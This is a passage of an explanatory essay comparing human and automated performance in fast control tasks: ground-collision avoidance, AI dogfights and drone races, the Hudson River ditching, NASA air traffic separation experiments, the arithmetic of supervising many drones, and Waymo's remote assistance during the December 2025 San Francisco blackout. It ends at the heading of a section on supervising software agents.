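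Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so if an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions pulled up too early, it would interrupt attacks and practice runs, and pilots would turn it off. In test flights, pilots dived towards the ground and judged whether the automatic recovery came too soon. They generally did not mind it if it started when they had about one and a half seconds or less left to act themselves. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and avoiding collisions third.

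Waiting this long also makes false alarms rarer. Ten seconds before impact, a healthy pilot in a dive will nearly always pull up, so an alert then would usually be unnecessary. With one second left, a pilot who hasn't pulled up is probably in trouble. The computer can wait for this better evidence because it reacts almost instantly.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the count may be higher by now. One of those pilots had passed out, as Jackman (2016) describes in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system could prevent 98% of those. Measuring its actual success rate would require counting both the crashes it prevented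 and those it should have prevented but didn't.

Auto GCAS works well because its task is narrow. It handles one danger with one basic manoeuvre and a map made in advance. The ground doesn't move, and no one else's instructions can conflict with the recovery. The computer can't protect the pilot from a new radio mast missing from the map, and pulling up won't help for long if the engine has failed.

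### Contests against expert pilots

Air combat is less predictable because the opponent is trying to win. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

The program may have beaten the pilot because it reacted faster, but better information or riskier tactics could also explain the win. The simulator gave the program the exact position and speed of both aircraft, while the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and had to find his opponent by looking. The program also made close head-on gun attacks, which the pilot had learned not to make because Air Force training rules forbid them as a collision risk.

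In 2023, AI programs flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not need to take over in the dogfights. The X-62A had no radar at the time and received its opponent's position by data link, so the programs did not have to search for the other aircraft. DARPA did not publish who won.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program from Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, where both sides rely on radar and data links. In the third flight, the target was a real Gripen. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled the pilot when to fire, but a person decided whether to shoot. Saab presented the flights as a demonstration and did not report a score against human pilots.

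Drone races allow a fairer comparison of speed between people and programs, because human racers fly by video from an onboard camera and a program can use one too.

| Contest | What the program had | What the people had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact data from the simulator | View through a headset | Program won 5–0 |
| Zurich drone races, 2022 | Onboard camera and motion sensors | Video from the drone | Program won 15 of 25 |
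| Abu Dhabi drone race, 2025 | Onboard camera and motion sensors | Video from the drone | Program won |

In the first set of races, Swift, a program from the University of Zurich, flew against three champions. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, compared with about 220 for the human pilots. A drone at 80 kilometres an hour travels about 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.9 metres in 220. People make up for part of this delay by planning ahead, since they know where the next gate is. Swift also had motion sensors, while its opponents stood on the ground and could not feel the drone turn, but their video refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

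In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a single forward-facing camera. This race and Swift's earlier ones show that a machine can see, choose and act faster than experts without perfect information. But both sides knew the course in advance. Most of Swift's ten losses came from crashes, and its makers had trained it for one track under steady lighting.

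### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft never got higher than about 3,060 feet. The crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike, and all 155 people aboard survived.

The crew had to decide where to land while trying to restart the engines. Their checklist for a double engine failure was little help in deciding where to land, because Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, and they had time for only part of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, straight after the engines failed, although the checklist put this step eleventh.

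He told NTSB investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had fallen short of the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. Teterboro, another nearby airport, seemed too far away, while the river was long, smooth and wide enough.

The NTSB had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. The pilots knew what was going to happen and turned towards an airport immediately.

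| Runway | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro 19 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 8 of 15 |

In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a crew needs to recognise the failure and decide what to do, and did not reach runway 13. One failed run proves little, since it would be unsurprising even if half of such attempts succeeded. But the result agrees with a later analysis, in which researchers used a flight-planning program and found that the plane could reach LaGuardia only if the approach began within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike.

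The program took less than a second to calculate each landing plan, so a similar computer could have shown the crew a runway while one was still within reach. However, the researchers had entered the engine failure as a given. In flight, the crew or an automated system would first have had to establish that the thrust was not coming back. Turning back at once would also have been risky. Even the pilots who knew what was coming missed the runway in seven of 15 runs, and around LaGuardia a miss could also have killed people on the ground. The right choice depends on how much weight to give such a crash compared with a ditching, and a planning program can only apply the weights its designers chose.

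According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of survival. The landing was partly automatic. In the last 100 feet, the captain pulled back on the control stick, and the flight computers limited how far the nose came up, as designed, to prevent a stall.

The best measurements of how AI handles long tasks come from software engineering. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon of the best public models had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about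 every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some tenfold increases in the horizon are also harder than others, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom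 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon also measures how long a task would take a person, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a model could make an urgent decision, such as choosing between a runway and a river in 35 seconds.

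## Experiments that raise air traffic and compare controllers with automation

The most direct way to test whether automation's advantage grows with complexity is to give people and software the same air traffic, then add aircraft. NASA's Ames Research Center in California began a series of such experiments in 2007, when US officials expected air traffic to triple by 2025. Most of the experiments test how well people and software keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

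### Homola's test at one, two and three times normal traffic

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In the "manual" runs, participants chose each change of route or altitude themselves and entered it with a planning tool. In the assisted runs, software could also suggest a change, and the participant could accept, modify or reject it. In the fully automated runs, the software resolved the conflicts alone.

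The software, developed by Heinz Erzberger of NASA, follows a fixed search procedure for each conflict. It picks an aircraft to move and lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference, which in this experiment was turns, then climbs, then descents. For each manoeuvre, it tries to work out a route the aircraft can fly and checks that route for conflicts with other traffic. If it finds no flyable route, or the route has a conflict, it tries the next manoeuvre.

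Nine people took part, each handling about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time in half-hour runs. Conflicts increased faster than traffic, as the number of aircraft pairs does. Each run had six to eight conflicts at normal traffic, about 32 at double and an average of 67 at triple. A new conflict therefore arose about every four minutes at normal traffic, every minute at double and every 27 seconds at triple.

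| Average separation violations per run | Normal traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Assisted | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Gap between manual and assisted | 0 | 1.25 | 24.06 |
| Fully automated | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

In the manual runs, violations equalled about 6% of the planned conflicts at double traffic and 42% at triple, compared with about 3% and 5% in the fully automated runs. The software's performance also declined as traffic grew, but much more slowly than that of people working without its suggestions.

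Homola used an interaction test to check whether the gap between manual and assisted runs changed with traffic. The test's F value compares the size of this change to how much it varied between participants. If traffic did not affect the gap, F would be close to 1, and a value as high as the 51.91 Homola found would occur less than 1% of the time. Separate tests found no difference between manual and assisted runs at normal traffic, a significant one at double and a much clearer one at triple.

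The software's advantage also grew in proportional terms. Assisted participants had 69% fewer violations than manual participants at double traffic and 85% fewer at triple traffic. Proportions matter here because the absolute gap can grow simply because violations increase in both groups.

The interaction test left out the fully automated runs. Homola assumed that the software would always respond to the same traffic in the same way, so he ran it only once on each of the two traffic scenarios at each level. At triple traffic, the automated runs had about an eighth as many violations as the manual runs, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

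Assisted participants did better than full automation at double traffic, but this result is much weaker. They had nine violations in 16 runs, and the software had two in two runs. If the software had had one violation fewer, it would have been slightly ahead. Participants could also act on a conflict 12 minutes before it was due, while the software waited until eight minutes before, to avoid moving aircraft for conflicts that might never happen. At triple traffic, full automation did slightly better than assisted participants.

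The suggestions also reduced workload and extra flying distance. At triple traffic, participants' peak workload averaged 6.4 out of 7 in manual runs and 4.1 in assisted runs. Aircraft that had to turn flew an extra 11.6 nautical miles on average in manual runs and 5.7 in assisted runs.

Participants relied on the software more as traffic grew, even though they liked its suggestions less.

| | Normal traffic | Double | Triple |
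|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resolutions for which participants used the software | 73% | 86% | 96% |
| Share of suggestions they modified | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Rating of suggestions, out of 7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Homola thinks participants may have come to use the software to save time. With a new conflict every 27 seconds, they had little chance to look for a better answer than the one it suggested. Relying on the suggestions did little harm here because they were usually good, but it would leave little protection against bad ones.

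### What Homola's participants did not have to do

The experiment tests only part of a controller's job. Even in the manual runs, software detected the conflicts. The screen coloured each conflicting pair according to the time left and dimmed all other aircraft. Homola told participants to trust these warnings completely. They did not have to make routine radio calls or hand aircraft over to other controllers. A participant could therefore do well while knowing little about the rest of the traffic, so the results are better evidence about resolving conflicts in time than about situation awareness.

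The simulated data were also cleaner than real data. Every aircraft's position updated once a second, and every aircraft could receive instructions by data link, which sends them as digital messages instead of by voice.

Only three of the eight people in the main analysis were retired controllers. Four were private pilots who had recently graduated in aviation, and one was preparing to apply for controller training. A fourth retired controller gave up during both manual runs at triple traffic, so Homola had to exclude that person from most comparisons. This exclusion probably makes the manual results look better than they should.

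Practice is unlikely to explain the results, because Homola arranged the twelve runs in a mirrored order. For example, participants did the manual runs at triple traffic third and tenth and the assisted ones sixth and seventh, so both had the same average position.

The absolute numbers do not apply to real control rooms. At normal traffic, participants had one violation in eight hours of manual control, which would be alarming in real life. Homola notes that even the automated results would be unacceptable in practice. The full design included a second program for last-minute conflicts, but he did not test that program.

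### Four stages of automation in 2012

In August 2012, NASA tested a wider range of controllers' work, including conflict detection. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes four stages in a possible move to automated control. Five FAA managers acted as controllers, each with one sector (a block of airspace). They did six 40-minute runs at each stage.

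| Stage | Peak aircraft per sector | Aircraft with data link | Who resolved conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | None | Controller, by voice |
| Minimum | 22 | 25% | Controller, with a planning tool |
| Moderate | 27 | 50% | Controller, with suggestions on request |
| Maximum | 36 | All | Software, with exceptions for the controller |

At the maximum stage, the software could send an aircraft a new route without a controller's approval, but only if the change added less than 90 seconds to the flight and stayed within set limits on turns, altitude and speed. Otherwise it flagged the conflict for the controller. This is management by exception, in which a person handles only the cases the machine flags.

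Across all the runs, the software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 losses of separation occurred. Fifteen of these losses came at the moderate stage, which had 1.5 times the baseline traffic. The maximum stage had as many losses as the baseline, even though it had twice the traffic. Controllers also rated their workload lowest at the maximum stage. At the moderate stage, they rated the operation unsafe 40% of the time.

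The moderate stage had about as many detected conflicts as the maximum stage, despite having fewer aircraft. Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers were creating new conflicts while resolving old ones. The controllers were also handling two kinds of aircraft at once, half that could receive digital instructions and half that needed a voice call.

In Homola's experiment, by contrast, participants who received suggestions did well even at double traffic. They only had to resolve conflicts, and all their aircraft had data link. The added duties and mixed equipment in the 2012 simulation may explain why similar help was not enough there, but the simulation can't confirm this because traffic, equipment, tools and responsibilities all changed from one stage to the next.

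The controllers also all went through the stages in the same order, from least to most automated, because people in trial runs had found it hard to keep track of the differences. They therefore had the most practice with the airspace by the maximum stage, which may have helped them there. But practice does not explain why they did worse at the moderate stage than at the two before it.

Controllers rated their own awareness highest at the maximum stage, at just above 10 on a scale from −5 to 13. These ratings came from SART, so automation that gives people less to do can raise the score even if they know no more about the traffic. The controllers were not asked factual questions that could have shown whether they knew more.

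### Where the automation struggled

Highly automated control can also deteriorate as traffic grows. In *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010) tested such control at about 1.5 and 2 times normal traffic. The higher level had about 35% more aircraft and 70% more conflicts, but losses of separation rose from 2 to 18. These counts are too small to give a reliable ratio, but the increase is probably real.

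The number of aircraft did not explain which sectors had the most trouble. One small sector had seven serious losses of separation, while a larger sector nearby with more aircraft had none. Many aircraft in the small sector were climbing from or descending to nearby airports, across the paths of others flying level. The small sector also received more than half of the last-minute turns that the software issued across the four sectors.

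The same project included four three-hour sessions with storms and arrival schedules. Prevot (2011), in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, reports that the traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation if nobody had intervened. The controllers and the software prevented 97% of them, leaving 42. Twenty of these came in the third hour, compared with ten in the first, so shorter experiments may miss some problems.

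*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, examined how these losses began. All 42 came from conflicts that the software detected less than three minutes ahead or not at all. None of the 2,458 conflicts it detected earlier led directly to a loss. In 69% of the losses, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending. Such an aircraft is harder to predict than one in level flight because its path depends on things the software may not know exactly, such as its weight and the wind.

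Controllers' workload rose when storms arrived but changed little with the number of aircraft. The software handled most of the separation, while controllers rerouted aircraft around storms and kept arrivals on schedule. They called the work in quiet periods "dull and boring" and said that spotting conflicts without the software would have been "almost impossible".

Storms also make conflicts harder for software to resolve. *Conflict resolution in the case of convective weather cell circumvention* summarises tests of an extended version of Erzberger's program by Love and colleagues. The program resolved 96% of conflicts between aircraft when there were no storms. In heavy traffic, it resolved 91% with moderate weather and 72% with bad weather, because storms leave fewer safe routes.

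### Finding conflicts as well as resolving them

Detecting conflicts is closer to situation awareness than choosing how to resolve them, and it is also harder for people in heavy traffic. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes a 2001 experiment by Galster and colleagues in which controllers missed more conflicts in heavy traffic than in medium traffic and took longer to notice the ones they found.

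Claudatos used data from eight retired controllers to see whether automating other tasks would help controllers detect conflicts. The controllers looked for conflicts in normal traffic and in 1.2 times the normal traffic. In some runs they also did routine tasks, such as handing aircraft over to the next sector, and in others software did these tasks. When the controllers did the routine tasks themselves, the extra traffic significantly reduced how far ahead they detected conflicts. When software did them, the reduction was not significant.

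However, the controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was light and the software was helping. Claudatos suggests they may have had too little to do. If so, the same software could help controllers when traffic is heavy but make them less attentive when it is light.

Letting software find the conflicts has a different drawback. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, 2015) tested eight retired controllers in two conditions. In one, they watched the traffic and pressed a key when they spotted a conflict. In the other, their screen showed no aircraft until software found a conflict, and then all the traffic appeared with the conflicting pair highlighted.

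| Conflicts resolved within 30 seconds of detection | Software detected | Controller detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 46% | 56% |
| 1.2 times normal | 51% | 64% |
| All | 49% | 59% |

Controllers who had been watching the traffic already knew what surrounded a conflict, so they could choose a safe change sooner. Those who had been facing a blank screen had to work this out after the traffic reappeared. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because labels sometimes overlapped when the traffic reappeared and a controller who pressed the key late would seem to have responded faster.

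Controllers can respond quickly once a conflict is detected and still resolve it late. They resolved many conflicts with less than 200 seconds left when they did the detecting themselves, but very few when software did it. Some of these delays were deliberate, because controllers were fitting the change into a larger plan. Automatic detection therefore gave them more time but reduced the understanding that would help them use it. When an aid misses a conflict, controllers have neither the extra time nor that understanding.

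### When the aid is wrong

These experiments support the claim that automation's advantage grows with traffic volume and the higher tempo it brings. They provide little evidence about novel situations, because the designers chose the traffic and knew what kinds of conflict the software would face. The results also depend heavily on how reliable the software is. In Homola's runs at triple traffic, if a detector had missed 5% of the 67 conflicts and nobody else had noticed those, there would have been about three more violations per run. That would have nearly doubled the number in the fully automated runs.

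*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced controllers and an aid that warned of conflicts. The setting was Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and take the main responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight* (Parasuraman and Metzger, 2005) notes that earlier simulations had shown that controllers struggled to find conflicts in time under this system without help.

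When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In the second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The aid could therefore be worse than no aid when it failed, even if it helped on average. Its value depends on how often it fails and how serious the missed conflicts are.

A larger study found a similar problem when automation failed completely. According to General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, people who had used higher levels of it were less able to detect collisions. She thought they had come to rely on it too much and found it hard to take back control.

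An automated aid can also cause harm when it acts on its own. In NASA's three-hour sessions, the software sent emergency turns directly to aircraft when a conflict was about two minutes away. Of the 42 losses of separation, 22 involved a turn that either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Many of these turns came late because the software detected the conflict late, so the losses do not prove that it chose the turns badly.

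An emergency turn also took the aircraft off its planned route. Until a controller put it back, the software could check for conflicts only five minutes ahead in a straight line, and some turns led to new conflicts. One controller said that people and automation seemed to have "fought against each other at times". At Überlingen, two reasonable plans had together led to a collision in much the same way. Several controllers wanted the option to switch off the emergency turns, and the 2012 simulation let controllers block individual turns.

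It is hard to predict whether a faulty aid does more harm in heavy or light traffic. In heavy traffic, people have less time to check the aid, and Homola's participants accepted nearly all of their aid's suggestions. In light traffic, people have time to check but may stop paying attention, as Claudatos's results suggest. To find out, an experiment would have to test reliable and faulty aids at both traffic levels. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a newer simulation with a program that resolves conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. Participants worked with the program, then with ordinary tools, and finally with automation that malfunctioned. Traffic was heavy in all three phases, so this design can't separate the two effects either.

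In the three-hour sessions, controllers planned routes around storms with a tool that assumed each storm would keep its size and shape. This error was harmless when storms were shrinking, because it left extra room, and controllers kept aircraft out of them almost completely. It was serious when storms were growing, because a route that looked clear could run into a storm a few minutes later. In the sessions with fewer aircraft, flights spent 29% as many minutes inside growing storms as they would have without rerouting. In the busier sessions, the figure was 49%.

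## One person supervising many machines

An air traffic controller can look after many aircraft partly because each one has a pilot. When software takes the pilot's place, one person may likewise be able to look after many vehicles by setting their goals, watching them and stepping in when needed. This is supervisory control. "Fan-out" is researchers' term for the number of machines one person can supervise. In simulations up to 2008, one person could supervise between one and twelve drones, depending partly on how much the drones could do by themselves.

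### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to that level. Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the operator for only IT of that. The fan-out (FO) is the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

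FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 10 seconds (the interaction time), one person can supervise seven drones. While one drone flies alone, the operator spends 10 seconds helping each of the other six, then returns to the first just as it needs help again. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, to 13.

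This is a best case, because it assumes the operator never rests and no two drones need help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example can be busy for 49 of every 70 seconds, which is enough for only four drones.

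### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell argue that the basic formula also leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add both kinds of wait together as WT and count them like extra interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from seven to 60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

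Counting waits this way makes sense when the operator has overlooked a problem, because that time is lost. It makes less sense when a vehicle is queued, because the operator is helping another vehicle and the formula already counts that time as interaction. Waits also get longer as vehicles are added, so a wait measured with four drones may underestimate the wait with seven. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not an accurate forecast.

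They measured the waits in a simulation. Each of the 12 participants, most of whom had military or flying experience, supervised four drones sent to destroy targets. The drones followed a plan, but events forced the operator to change it 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

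| What the drone was waiting for | Average wait recorded |
|---|---|
| The operator to notice the problem | 264 seconds |
| The operator to solve it | 82 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35 seconds |

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. In a typical case, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. For the busier session, counting the waits lowered predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% was for management by exception, so even operators with little routine work were slow to notice some problems.

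People did worst with the version that highlighted busy periods, which was meant to help them. They kept trying to perfect the schedule for later and lost track of what the drones were doing now. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

The experimenters also inferred lost awareness from behaviour. If a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, they counted the time as a lapse, although some of these operators may have been thinking. They could not separately measure the time an operator needs to regain awareness of a drone's situation after switching to it, so the interaction time includes it.

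A high fan-out can also hide serious mistakes. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that management by exception did best on several measures in the same simulation, but that drones managed this way mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often. The number of vehicles a person can supervise therefore depends on which failures count as unacceptable.

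### When more vehicles get less done

An operator who has reached the limit can still take on more vehicles, but they won't add much output. In the example, each 10-second intervention lets one drone work for 60 seconds, so an operator who never stops can keep an average of six drones working. Any others wait for the operator. If a larger fleet also makes each intervention take longer, because the operator has to remember what each drone was doing, total output falls.

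| Drones | Seconds per intervention | Average number working |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 4 |

As one operator supervises more unmanned vehicles, each additional vehicle adds less to what the mission achieves, and eventually adding more reduces the total. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) drew this pattern from a search of earlier studies and, in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of an operator to account for it.

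The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as some break down and others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next. When the number rose by eight, people were less accurate than when it stayed the same, and when it fell by eight, they were more accurate.

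Workload ratings followed a different pattern. After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as they did for the same number without a change, as if the earlier effort still affected them. The effect disappeared after large changes. The study was small. Because a real system could report a missing drone automatically, the study is also better evidence about how people keep track of a group than about how they supervise one. Hunt and colleagues also point out that fan-out varies so widely with the task, the controls and the vehicles' behaviour that no single figure applies everywhere.

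### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on a US army base. They concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

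The robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives and intelligence, and then had to find and secure an important target. Some tags could disable a robot that came too close. The commander worked from a nearby building, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the robots in it.

Supervising here was quite different from supervising in the drone simulation, because the commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as to inspect the outside of a building. Software could choose suitable robots, each robot planned its own route, and drones flew back by themselves when they were disabled or had finished. On the day senior guests visited, the opening plan used eight orders to send out dozens of robots. In terms of fan-out, the commander was supervising closer to eight tasks than a hundred machines.

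Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and reactivated disabled drones, and one team member told the commander which plans and orders to issue. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work among five roles. Its commander kept track of the situation but did not command the swarm directly, while an operator turned the plan into orders and an engineer monitored the robots' condition.

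The figure of 100 includes both real and simulated robots. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the number reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The robots were not all active at once, because the scenario disabled many of them early on.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, speech and background noise. About 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold, which the researchers write was crossed "frequently". These estimates came from eight of the twelve shifts measured. The share was 16% while the visitors were watching and the team was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible.

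These estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, which is probably a large part of this job, using average values from a model of a different task. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might find the job harder.

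The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range, so the number of robots did not explain the worst overload. One commander felt overloaded when he had to pick robots one by one because the software might otherwise choose real ones that had people standing among them. He also described "flying blind" when he gave orders while the robots' positions on his display were at least half a minute out of date.

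OFFSET therefore shows that one person can direct a very large number of robots if they operate autonomously and the person gives orders to groups of them. It doesn't show that the person knows what each robot is doing, and nobody tested the commanders' awareness with factual questions. The robots were also cheap enough that losing some was acceptable, whereas a taxi company can't accept losing cars.

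### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are now the largest everyday case of a few people supporting many vehicles. A Waymo car can send a question to a remote agent when its software has low confidence about a situation. The agent gives information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. This is close to management by exception, but a car may stop until the agent replies.

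In February 2026, about 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to a company post on remote assistance (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. If a typical answer took 30 seconds, the agents would be fully occupied once each car requested help about every 21 minutes. The cars in use could probably request help more often than that, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

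Senator Markey's office (2026) sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and said it found "a patchwork of safety practices" across the industry. The number of cars per agent is a poor guide to safety on its own, because safety also depends on how often agents receive requests for help and what happens to the cars while they wait.

### When many cars ask at once

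The fan-out formula works best when vehicles need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars encountered dark traffic lights at the same time. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company, citing trade secrets, declined at a January hearing to tell California's Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the number three weeks later in a filing to the commission (Waymo, 2026).

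The filing counts 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total doesn't show how many cars were stuck waiting for an agent.

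The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The city identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights start to fail, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
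| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above normal, and agents take longer to reply |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports |

Emergency dispatchers also faced a queue when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

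The city admits that its records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. It also thinks staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work. Neither account includes the number of requests or the agents' response times, which would show directly how overloaded the agents were.

A queue can grow quickly even when demand is only slightly above capacity. If 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 140 in total. If cars send 160 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait more than two minutes. Stopped cars can also hold up other cars, which may then ask for help.

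Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. In terms of the formula, the alert shortens the time before people notice a problem, and marking the area lengthens the neglect time. But the confirmations were meant to stop a car from entering an intersection when it shouldn't, so fewer of them means relying more on the car's own decisions.

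Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Missy Cummings, who developed the fan-out formula with waiting times, argued that it showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Both views fit the evidence. The cars could usually handle a dark signal, but the company's rules for requesting help dated from when its fleet was much smaller.

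### Supervising software agents

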